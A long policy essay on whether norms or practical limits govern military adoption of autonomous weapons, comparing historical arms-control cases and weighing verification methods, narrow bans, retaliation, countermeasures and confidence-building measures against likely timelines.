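The appendix counts restraint as success whatever caused it. Four of the successes kept some or all weapons out of Antarctica, outer space, the moon and the seabed, where most states had little reason to put them. The entries also overlap. Six concern poison or gas in modern times, and five of those count as successes, but a single entry covers five nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow.

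The list leaves out most attempts at regulation that failed in negotiation. The Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which states never adopted, have no entry of their own. If talks on autonomous weapons ended without a treaty, they might not appear in a list like this either.

Some of the ratings are also out of date or debatable. The appendix counts nuclear agreements as a success, but the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Five countries have left the mine treaty since the appendix came out. The study describes the cluster munitions ban as "less successful" than the mine ban, but its appendix gives both the same rating.

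Where the only motive for limiting a weapon was to spare people unnecessary suffering, 8 of 10 attempts with known outcomes were at least largely successful, compared with 2 of 8 where the only motive was to reduce civilian casualties. The difference is probably due to the weapons' military value. An injury causes unnecessary suffering when it goes beyond what is needed to disable a soldier, so an army loses little by giving up weapons that cause such injuries. Submarines and bombers endangered civilians, but they did something armed forces badly wanted done.

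Autonomous weapons fit better with the civilian-casualty cases, because they inflict ordinary wounds and campaigners worry partly about whom the weapons will hit. One in four is therefore a more sensible starting point than 61%, although eight cases can't support a precise estimate. Campaigners can reply that the two successes, the bans on mines and cluster munitions, are the two most recent of the eight.

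The form of the rule also seems to matter. Eight of 13 outright bans on use were at least largely successful, compared with none of the three attempts to regulate how armies used a weapon. One of those three had mixed results.

### What adoption-capacity theory adds

How soon an army has a weapon in large numbers depends on more than whether it wants the weapon. According to Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which he developed to explain why military innovations spread at different speeds, an innovation spreads faster if each unit is cheap and armed forces don't have to reorganize much to use it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies the theory to AI. A civilian market helps because companies then pay for much of the development. Reorganization is hardest when it changes what a service considers its main job or threatens its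 most prestigious people, such as fighter pilots.

In Horowitz's account, moral objections played no part in how navies adopted the aircraft carrier. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first valued it mainly for launching planes that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

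#### Cheap guidance modules

Terminal guidance is cheap and easy for units to adopt. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) puts The Fourth Law's module at $300 per drone, well above the $50 to $100 the company has given. Even at $300, the module would pay for itself on a $500 drone if it raised the success rate from 15% to 24%. The pilot keeps the same job in the same unit and needs little extra training.

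Adoption-capacity theory therefore predicts fast adoption, which happened in 2025. But it would have predicted the same in 2024, when the modules were already affordable and most drones still flew without them. The modules were not yet reliable in 2024, and the theory is about innovations that work, so it has to be combined with value over replacement.

#### Large uncrewed aircraft

A large uncrewed aircraft costs far more, but much of the difficulty in adopting one is organizational, because it competes with the pilots who often run air forces. The US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, and Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance. He also points out that an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that a pilot flies remotely, would look the same if software flew it.

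Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes a similar problem with helicopters. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones, mainly to find targets for the helicopter crews. Some units began leaving their Shadows behind on combat deployments, but the Army kept the program until 2025. In 2016 the general who ran the Army's aviation center warned that too many drones would mean "taking away from manned platforms."

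Steckler expects large aircraft to have the sensors and computing power for capable autonomy soon, whereas small drones still need breakthroughs. Technology therefore favors large aircraft, while cost and organization favor small drones. So far small drones have spread much faster, which suggests that cost and organization matter more than technology, at least while armies need no autonomy beyond terminal guidance.

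#### Autonomous command systems

Command software can choose which targets an armed force attacks and which weapons it uses. Once a company has trained the software, copies cost little, though running it takes a lot of computing power. The Pentagon's Maven system began as a program for analyzing drone video and now helps commanders process targets. Steckler cites an official who said that image recognition raised Maven's output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

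In 2018 Horowitz thought Maven would be fairly easy to adopt, because it made existing work faster without threatening anyone's status. Adoption-capacity theory predicts that commanders would resist software that ordered attacks by itself, whatever they thought of the ethics, because it would take over part of their job. Commanders can be reluctant to use AI well before it has that much control. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

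Commanders who insist on approving attacks may be following a norm, protecting their authority or doubting the software. The rule looks the same in each case, so it is ambiguous evidence of whether norms or practical limits are slowing adoption.

#### What the theory leaves out

Adoption-capacity theory covers an army's ability to adopt a weapon more fully than its need for one. Steckler reports that senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fiber-optic drones, because the drones seemed low-tech. Losing ground to Russia changed their minds. The United States has more money but has not faced that pressure.

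*Engines of power* argues that armed forces take a long time to adopt general-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI widely, which is another reason to doubt that autonomous weapons will spread quickly. Norms can add to such delays even when nobody objects to the weapons on moral grounds. Horowitz notes that armed forces often copy the most powerful militaries even when doing so doesn't suit their own needs. An air force might keep a few expensive crewed jets instead of buying swarms of cheap drones because a serious air force is expected to have jets.

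### Predictions for four tasks

Practical causes and norms give similar predictions for most of the tasks an army might hand to software, as this comparison shows.

| Task | If practical causes decide | If norms decide | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defense | Early, because people react too slowly | Early, against missiles and drones | Routine |
| Attacks on vehicles | Fast, once software beats pilots | Slow, with a person choosing targets | Terminal guidance common, autonomous target selection rare |
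| Attacks on people | Late, except where civilians have left | Last or never | A few reports |
| Nuclear command | Warning early, launch late or never | No launch without a person | Semi-automated warning |

Both explanations can account for why air defense was automated first. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that the speed of incoming rockets and missiles already forces armed forces to automate the close defense of ships, bases and vehicles. The targets are machines, they stand out on radar, and a late decision is useless. This is evidence against a norm that bars software from using force at all, but it doesn't show whether armies would accept software that selects people as targets.

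Attacks on vehicles are a better test because the two explanations make different predictions about them as software improves. If practical limits are slowing adoption, autonomous target selection will rise rapidly once software can find a tank as reliably as a pilot can. If norms are slowing it, armies will still have a person choose the target.

That point had not arrived by Steckler's account of August 2026, in which people still outperform the available systems. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. A drone that keeps its pilot connected can still beat the alternatives. In the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition, a fiber-optic drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. Steckler also writes that every uncrewed system in the war needs at least one pilot, which is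 true of the great majority, though the V2U is probably an exception.

People object most strongly to autonomous attacks on humans. These attacks are also hard to automate, because software is bad at telling soldiers from civilians, and fighting soldiers from surrendering ones. But almost all civilians have left some areas along the front in Ukraine. An army that cared only about results could send drones there to attack anyone they found, provided its own soldiers were elsewhere. If practical limits determine the pace of adoption, autonomous attacks on people should become regular in such areas before they do in cities. The trial near Bakhmut fits this prediction. The developer has not repeated it, which could reflect disapproval, the mediocre results or the risk to Ukrainian troops.

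Attacks on objects can also be hard to separate from attacks on people. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was heading for a gas station.

Adoption is hardest to predict from usefulness alone in nuclear command. Automating the warning is useful because a missile may be only minutes away. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before the rules needed to manage it are in place.

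Automating nuclear launch could be useful too. A threat is more believable if the leader who made it can no longer back down, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If the practical explanation counted only this benefit, it would predict automated launch. But a false alarm could trigger a launch and lead to retaliation that destroys the country that built the system, and few leaders want to give up their most important decision. No government has said that it lets software order a launch on its own. Fear of error and leaders' desire to keep control are enough to explain this, so it is weak evidence for a moral norm.

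The order in which armies have adopted autonomous weapons so far therefore can't show which explanation is right. The most informative evidence would be what armies do once software can find vehicles as well as pilots can, or in areas where only soldiers remain.

### How long practical obstacles last

Practical limits would offer little reassurance if they were about to disappear. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, and two years later the decline has slowed to about 4.7-fold a year.

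The hardware improves much more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The difference matters for a drone that has to carry its own computer. Suppose that recognizing targets reliably takes computing that costs 100 times too much for a disposable drone. That obstacle would last less than two years with 13-fold improvement a year, three years with 4.7-fold improvement, and more than eleven if only the chips improved.

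A small drone is likely to fall between the extremes. Better methods let a smaller program do the same work, but a jammed drone can't use a data center's chips. The 13-fold figure comes from tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and Roodman and Bye caution that tests are an imperfect guide to real costs. Steckler reports that the recognition models usually fitted to drones have mostly stopped improving on leading tests. The best models that run on small devices do about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

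Armies may not wait for near-perfect software, though. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* points out that armed forces tolerate many accidents. From 2006 to 2020, accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members, almost a third of those who died. The Pentagon kept developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, after four crashes killed 30 people. An army that accepts such losses from an aircraft might also accept a drone that sometimes attacks the wrong truck.

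#### What better software does not fix

Some obstacles have little to do with the price of AI. Drones need batteries, and Roodman and Bye find that AI has become cheaper 18 times faster than lithium batteries, which implies that battery prices fall by roughly 13% a year. Drones also need cameras that can see through smoke and at night. Enemies also adapt to AI. American marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes, and Steckler cites reports that China trains soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data.

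Companies also need data to train the software. The self-driving car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and the cars still sometimes need help from remote staff. No army has comparable data from a battlefield it hasn't yet fought on.

Manufacturing is another constraint. Steckler quotes one drone manufacturer as saying that building drones in the United States is 100 times more expensive, because American rules limit Chinese parts. A Ukrainian manufacturer pays its workers about $500 a month, while comparable American workers earn more than $5,000. A shortage of launchers can also hold an army back. In Ukraine, catapults for medium-sized and larger drones are scarce and break after about twenty launches.

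Then the army has to test the weapons, train people to use them and keep drones, aircraft and artillery out of one another's way. THAAD, an American missile defense system, began testing in 1995 and reached the field in 2008. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to approve an uncrewed system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks because the drones are cheap and units stop using the bad ones. The same approach would be much riskier for a weapon that might attack its own side.

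Steckler sorts the obstacles to American adoption into eight groups: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. He expects a major war to remove most political resistance and much of the bureaucracy. Culture would change more slowly, and the hardest industrial and integration problems would remain. Public moral objections belong mainly to the political group, so if he is right, norms slow adoption most in peacetime, when armies need the weapons least.

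Falling AI costs should speed up adoption most in Ukraine and Russia, which already have large numbers of drones, crews and factories and mainly lack software they can trust. Limited access to chips is unlikely to stop Russia. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the small Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone isn't sold in Russia but is available from resellers. In the United States, better software would leave many of the main obstacles in place.

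### Weapons missing from the record

The most serious problem with this comparison is that a norm can stop a weapon before anyone proposes it, which leaves no record. If an engineer thinks of a cheap and effective weapon, finds it monstrous and never mentions it, the norm has worked perfectly, but historians will find no canceled program or refused request. A study of known weapons will therefore tend to miss norms where they are strongest.

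Expanding bullets suggest what an explanation based only on practical limits might miss. Police forces and civilians use them regularly, so they work and are easy to buy, but many armies have kept to a ban from 1899. CNAS attributes this restraint largely to that ban and an earlier one on exploding bullets. Most soldiers probably never think of asking for them. Armies give up little, since ordinary bullets also disable people, but the case shows that a norm can last more than a century without much argument.

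The 13 cases in the table are also a small, non-random sample. Six are machines that no rule forbade, so they were always likely to support practical causes. Among the other seven, restraint mostly held for gas and cluster munitions. It failed for submarines and bombing, and often failed for mines where their value rose. Restraint has not really been tested for blinding lasers or autonomous target selection. On these seven cases, the two explanations perform much more similarly than the whole table suggests. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States, Europe and the war in Ukraine, with little from inside China's armed forces.

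Norms can also affect how useful autonomous weapons are. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. If objections like these kept skilled engineers away from military software, norms caused some of today's unreliability. The protest probably had a modest effect on Maven itself, because the program continued without Google and grew. In 2025 Google dropped its ban on using AI in weapons. But nobody can measure how much better military software would be if engineers had never objected to working on it.

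This problem matters less for short forecasts than for long ones. Public attitudes and military budgets usually change little over a year or two, while software and the situation at the front can change within months, so practical causes should predict the pace fairly well. Over 20 years, stigma can make a weapon worse by depriving it of money and trained crews, as it may have done to gas in Britain between the world wars.

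## What this means for arms control

If practical limits mostly set the pace of adoption, disapproval alone is unlikely to stop an army that badly needs autonomous weapons. People who want limits could seek a broad ban without the main military powers, write narrow rules for the worst uses, rely on enemies' fear of each other, make the weapons less useful, or begin with small steps that build confidence. Most of these work better if states can tell whether others are cheating.

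### A software update can remove human control

Suppose inspectors visit a base that stores 1,000 armed drones. The software recognizes vehicles, marks them on a screen and waits for a pilot to approve an attack. The inspectors read the code and confirm that it requires approval. That night a technician sends out a new version without the approval step. The drones now choose their own targets, but they have the same shape, weight, camera and computer as before.

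*Computing on the Fly* (2026), a paper on drone computing, predicts that drone fleets will receive new AI models by wireless update, thousands of vehicles at a time. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), the drone researcher Kallenborn points out that autonomy might be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon, in which case making the weapon autonomous would not require an update.

Nuclear inspectors can often measure what they need to know, but no instrument can tell a banned targeting program from a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

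*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted from a CNAS study by Lamberth and Scharre, suggests two ways to deal with software updates. A device on each weapon could alert inspectors whenever the software changes, or engineers could build the permitted code into hardware that nobody can rewrite. With alerts, a routine update on the eve of a conflict could look like cheating. Fixed hardware would go out of date quickly if it contained the recognition software. A chip that contained only the approval step would stay useful longer, but an army could replace it.

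#### Limits on what inspectors can see

States could avoid the problem of verifying software by limiting physical features instead. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of a ban on all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because inspectors could count missiles more easily than check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) agrees that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to check, but thinks it is too late for one. About 40 countries already own armed drones. Under such a ban, Ukraine would have to give up the piloted drones that carry out most of its strikes in order to prevent autonomous weapons, which it has barely used.

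A less demanding rule would require every armed drone to have a working communication link, by radio or cable. Kallenborn considers the lack of any way to receive commands strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. The Russian V2U would have violated such a rule, if Ukrainian specialists are right that its wreckage contained no communication parts. A drone with a radio could still choose its own targets, so the requirement could support a rule on human control but not replace it.

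#### Checking attacks afterward

Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud have proposed checking attacks rather than weapons. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands sent, while the weapon would record its own actions. The army would keep the recordings, and software would turn each one into a hash, a short code that does not reveal what is in the recording but would no longer match it if anyone altered it. International inspectors would collect the codes. Months later, they could ask for the recordings of selected attacks and check them against the codes.

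This would protect military secrets during the fighting, and Altmann expects it to cost little. But an army could leave the recorder off a drone it meant to use autonomously. Investigators who recovered the wreckage might expose this by asking for the matching recording. Most FPVs destroy themselves when they attack, so they would have to send their data to the control station first. A drone with terminal guidance could perhaps send them at lock-on, before jamming cut the link.

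Kallenborn would also look for reactions too fast for a person, or hundreds of drones adapting together to events. These clues can mislead because drones flying preset routes may look coordinated. Military drones may also encrypt or destroy their data.

#### Chips that report on themselves

Some researchers want to build verification into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done or would do. If inspectors tested a random one in 1,000 finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, the chance would be about 10% for 100 devices and more than 99% for 5,000. Sampling would therefore be likely to catch cheating on the scale that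 matters in a large war.

However, it would catch only tampering done before the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a companion report, calls the use of such chips in drones more speculative, partly because a state might replace them once a conflict began. Aarne and Petrie also aim their scheme at the most powerful chips and accept that small amounts of computing power would escape it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise focuses on large-scale AI, with measures such as checking that chips do not go to undeclared data centers. A drone needs only a small computer, like the one in the Zaporizhzhia wreck.

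*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes digital locks that would block certain attacks until a commander and a legal officer both approve. The locks could help a government control its own forces, but a government that wanted to cheat could presumably remove them.

These methods might reveal large or repeated violations after the fact. But a threatened state would most want to know beforehand that an enemy's drones will wait for a person to approve an attack, and these methods cannot assure it of that.

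### A broad ban without the main military powers

After the November conference in Geneva, Løvold concluded that states serious about limits would have to pursue them outside the CCW. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues recommend the method that produced the cluster munitions convention. Under this method, states would agree on the goal before talks began, set a deadline, allow decisions by vote and include civil society groups.

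Such talks would start with broad support, but that support is no longer clearly growing. Votes for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons peaked in 2024. Asia Times reports that they fell to 156 in November 2025, and they recovered most of that loss in October 2026. The resolutions commit states to very little, so some of their supporters would not sign a treaty.

Supporters of a ban expect the norm it creates to influence even governments that do not join, as the stigma against mines and cluster munitions did for a time. But the ban would mostly bind states that do not have the weapons, while Russia, the United States and Israel would continue developing them. States that fear invasion might refuse to join or later withdraw, as five did from the mine treaty.

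Many of the states that would join a treaty on autonomous weapons are possible future buyers. Drones with autonomous target selection could become cheap enough for almost any army, so a treaty that keeps 100 governments from buying them could matter even if it has no effect in Ukraine. Those governments would also find it easier to renounce the weapons now than after training units to use them.

A treaty is possible without inspections. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They see this as a weakness. They also found no new agreements with independent verification in the 2000s, down from 17 in the 1990s. A ban without the major powers would probably have to start with voluntary reports and any evidence investigators could find in wreckage.

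### Narrow rules with a clear line

A narrower treaty could ban autonomous attacks on people and leave missile defenses and most attacks on equipment to other rules. Outright bans have a better record than rules on use, and the public objects most strongly to autonomous weapons that target people. Armies would also give up less than under a ban on all autonomous weapons, because software is still bad at recognizing surrender.

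Tanks and trucks have people inside, which blurs the line between targeting vehicles and targeting people. The rule would have to cover weapons designed to select people as targets, much as the laser protocol covers lasers designed to blind. Investigators could then check whether a drone's recognition software included people among its targets. That would not settle every case, because a pilot might use the same software to find soldiers and then choose one to attack.

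Armies may come to want these weapons badly. In Ukraine, small groups of infantry slip through thinly held lines, and drones that hunted them without a pilot would need fewer of the army's scarce operators. If the practical explanation is right, a rule would come under the most pressure here. Supporters of the rule can reply that terminal guidance already lets pilots attack soldiers through jamming, so the rule would forbid only drones that hunt soldiers without a pilot. Commanders also have their own reason to keep a person involved when friendly and enemy soldiers are close together and look alike to a camera.

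A ban on AI control of nuclear launch would require governments to give up even less, since none admits to wanting such control. In February 2023 the US State Department issued a declaration that called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, Péczeli (2024) thinks such commitments are difficult or impossible to verify but could gradually make some practices unacceptable.

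Leaders already have good reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves, so a promise to do so does not have to overcome a strong temptation. This weakens the objection that nobody should trust a promise about secret software with so much at stake. The promise would also give officials an argument against any later proposal to automate launch. The word "informing" may matter more, because a president who personally orders a launch could still be acting on a false warning from AI.

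### Restraint through fear of retaliation

Enemies sometimes hold back because each expects the other to respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study in which the political scientist James Morrow examined how states followed the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties helped by making clear what both sides should avoid. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare," though democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an enemy had stopped.

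For arms control to work, each side must be able to see what the other is doing. Soldiers usually know when they have been gassed, but they cannot tell whether a program chose them as a target. Londoners in 1940 similarly could not tell a stray bomb from a deliberate one. Each side must also lose more from the enemy's use of autonomous weapons than it gains from its own. Ukraine has a worse shortage of soldiers than Russia, so it may have more to gain from drones that need no pilots.

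Verification could be easier if Russia and Ukraine agreed on a visible limit, such as using no armed drones without a communication link. Both armies collect enemy wreckage, so each could check whether the other was complying. But Russia's V2U has probably already operated without a link, and fear of falling behind now gives Ukraine a reason to develop autonomous weapons.

Retaliation is more promising as a restraint between nuclear powers in peacetime. Péczeli suggests that they promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems and threaten to answer any violation in kind. Each has a great deal to lose if the other side's leaders stop trusting their own warning systems. An equivalent shared interest would be much harder to find between two infantry brigades.

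### Making the weapons less worth using

Governments could try to make autonomous weapons less useful, as masks and protective suits did with poison gas, instead of asking armies to give them up while they are useful.

#### Countermeasures and components

Defenses against drones are improving. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose a system called Bullfrog that detects and tracks drones and aims guns at them automatically, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). But guns and nets stop piloted drones as well as autonomous ones, so they do little to change an army's choice between the two. Jamming gives armies a reason to choose autonomous drones, because it stops only the piloted ones.

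Two other measures would reduce the advantage of autonomous weapons over remotely piloted ones. Defenders can use decoys and unusual paint to fool recognition software, although a drone may then attack a civilian truck by mistake. Governments can also give pilots longer fiber-optic cables and radios that are harder to jam. These better connections give an army less reason to do without pilots, but they help mainly at short range.

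Controls on components are less promising. Lamberth and Scharre argue that chip restrictions work best for limiting the training of large AI models, because running a trained model takes much less computing power. Russia built the V2U despite sanctions.

#### Tests and certification

Strict tests could slow adoption wherever software is unreliable. A 2014 paper, *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, proposed that an authority approve each type of robot, as governments do with cars, and that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that the software is correct. Such a proof can show that a drone stays inside its assigned area, but it is hard to prove that the drone will recognize a tank, because nobody can define exactly what every tank looks like through a dirty lens.

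American policy already calls for evidence that a weapon will behave predictably, and Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* argues that the software largely determines whether a weapon can provide that evidence. Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association reports that it is uncertain whether the Senate's draft rules on autonomous weapons will become law, and that the House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive.

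Even a government with no interest in arms control has some reason to test its weapons, because an army that skips tests risks killing its own soldiers. Still, testing is likely to slow the states that take it seriously more than those that don't. Testing rules would have the most effect if allies adopted the same standards and refused to buy weapons that failed them.

#### Why impracticality is not enough

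The weapons' current faults are a weak reason to do without a treaty, because engineers are being paid to fix them. In 2025, terminal guidance went from unreliable to mass-produced within months. Campaigners who object to autonomous weapons only because they miss tanks will have no argument left once the weapons become accurate.

This argument is right about simply waiting, but less convincing about practical limits that someone actively maintains. Protective gear still works against gas because defenders kept improving it. Recognition software will probably be harder to hold back than gas. Developers can retrain it on pictures of the latest decoys and send the new version to every drone, while a new nerve agent would need factories and shells.

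Making autonomous weapons less useful would therefore mainly gain time. It could help a rule last, because armies would lose less by obeying it, but it would not give armies a reason to stop using the weapons once the software improved.

### Confidence-building steps

Governments that cannot agree on limits may still want to avoid an accidental war. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vessels, modeled on the 1972 U.S.-Soviet accord to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. It could set out how an uncrewed ship should behave near other ships and how an armed one should signal before using force.

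Suppose a faulty sensor makes an autonomous patrol boat turn toward a foreign warship. The boat has no crew for the warship's captain to call, and the captain has perhaps two minutes to decide whether to fire. A hotline to the boat's headquarters would let the captain ask whether the turn was deliberate, and officers there could stop the boat or admit that they had lost control of it.

Marking would help the captain identify the boat. The 2014 paper proposed that autonomous weapons carry "a fixed distinctive sign recognizable at a distance," as the Geneva Conventions require of some combatants. It also proposed that each machine have a registered custodian and a secret digital key built into its hardware. Other ships could use the matching public key to confirm the machine's identity. In wartime, a visible sign would help the enemy find the weapon, just as surfacing exposed submarines. Marking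 is therefore much better suited to peacetime patrols than to the front in Ukraine.

Confidence-building measures depend only on a shared fear of accidents, not on stigma or bad software. This is probably why Fujimoto and Benz favor them while doubting that the time is right for AI arms control. Informal measures are also faster to negotiate than treaties, as Péczeli notes, but governments can easily drop them.

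Campaigners may worry that hotlines and codes of conduct will become a substitute for limits, and the American preference for a nonbinding document gives them some reason to. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* presents the other view, held by some policymakers, that nonbinding agreements can influence behavior and prepare the way for law. Both views could be true, since confidence-building could prevent a crisis at sea without slowing adoption, and might even speed it up slightly by making the weapons seem safer to deploy.

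### How much time is left

States find it easiest to renounce a weapon before they depend on it, but that is also when they know least about what to limit. The 1899 ban on gas shells did not cover canisters, which Germany used for its first large chlorine attack in 1915. In 1907 states banned bombing undefended cities without realizing how poorly air defenses would protect other cities.

A 2018 paper for ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, proposed that states first renounce fully autonomous weapons in general terms and add detailed limits as they learned more. This would establish the principle early, but governments would sign without knowing which weapons they might later have to give up. A rule based on a weapon's purpose, like the ban on blinding lasers, reduces that uncertainty.

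Altmann wrote in April 2024 that weapons able to search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from possible early models in Libya and Ukraine, and that the chance to ban them might disappear within a few years. Harpy had been searching for radars since around 1990, so Altmann's claim was true only of weapons that search for a broader range of targets. The chance to ban some types passed long ago. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025) says that in 1943 the United States first used a torpedo that homed in on the sound of submarines.

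| Weapon | Use in late 2026 | Is there still time for a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedoes and missile defenses | Routine | No, only for rules on use |
| Munitions that hunt radars | In several armed forces | No |
| Automated guns against drones | Entering service | Barely, and few states want one |
| Drones that select vehicles | Trials and small-scale use | Perhaps, but not for long |
| Drones that select people | A few reports | Yes, outside the countries most likely to use them first |
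| Software that orders a nuclear launch | None known | Yes |

Activists quoted by ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few places, but that such use is not widespread. The forecast by Walrus, the Ukrainian developer, suggests wider use by about the second half of 2027, before the CCW's experts have to report in 2028. Even if talks outside the CCW began in early 2027 and moved as fast as those on mines, governments would probably not sign a treaty before 2028.

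Walrus may be too optimistic about the software, as developers often are. But if he is roughly right, a treaty to stop all drones from selecting vehicles will come after armies have begun to rely on drones that do. Rules on attacks against people and on nuclear launch are more likely to come in time. They also require less guesswork, because negotiators can define what software must not do without knowing how future versions will work.
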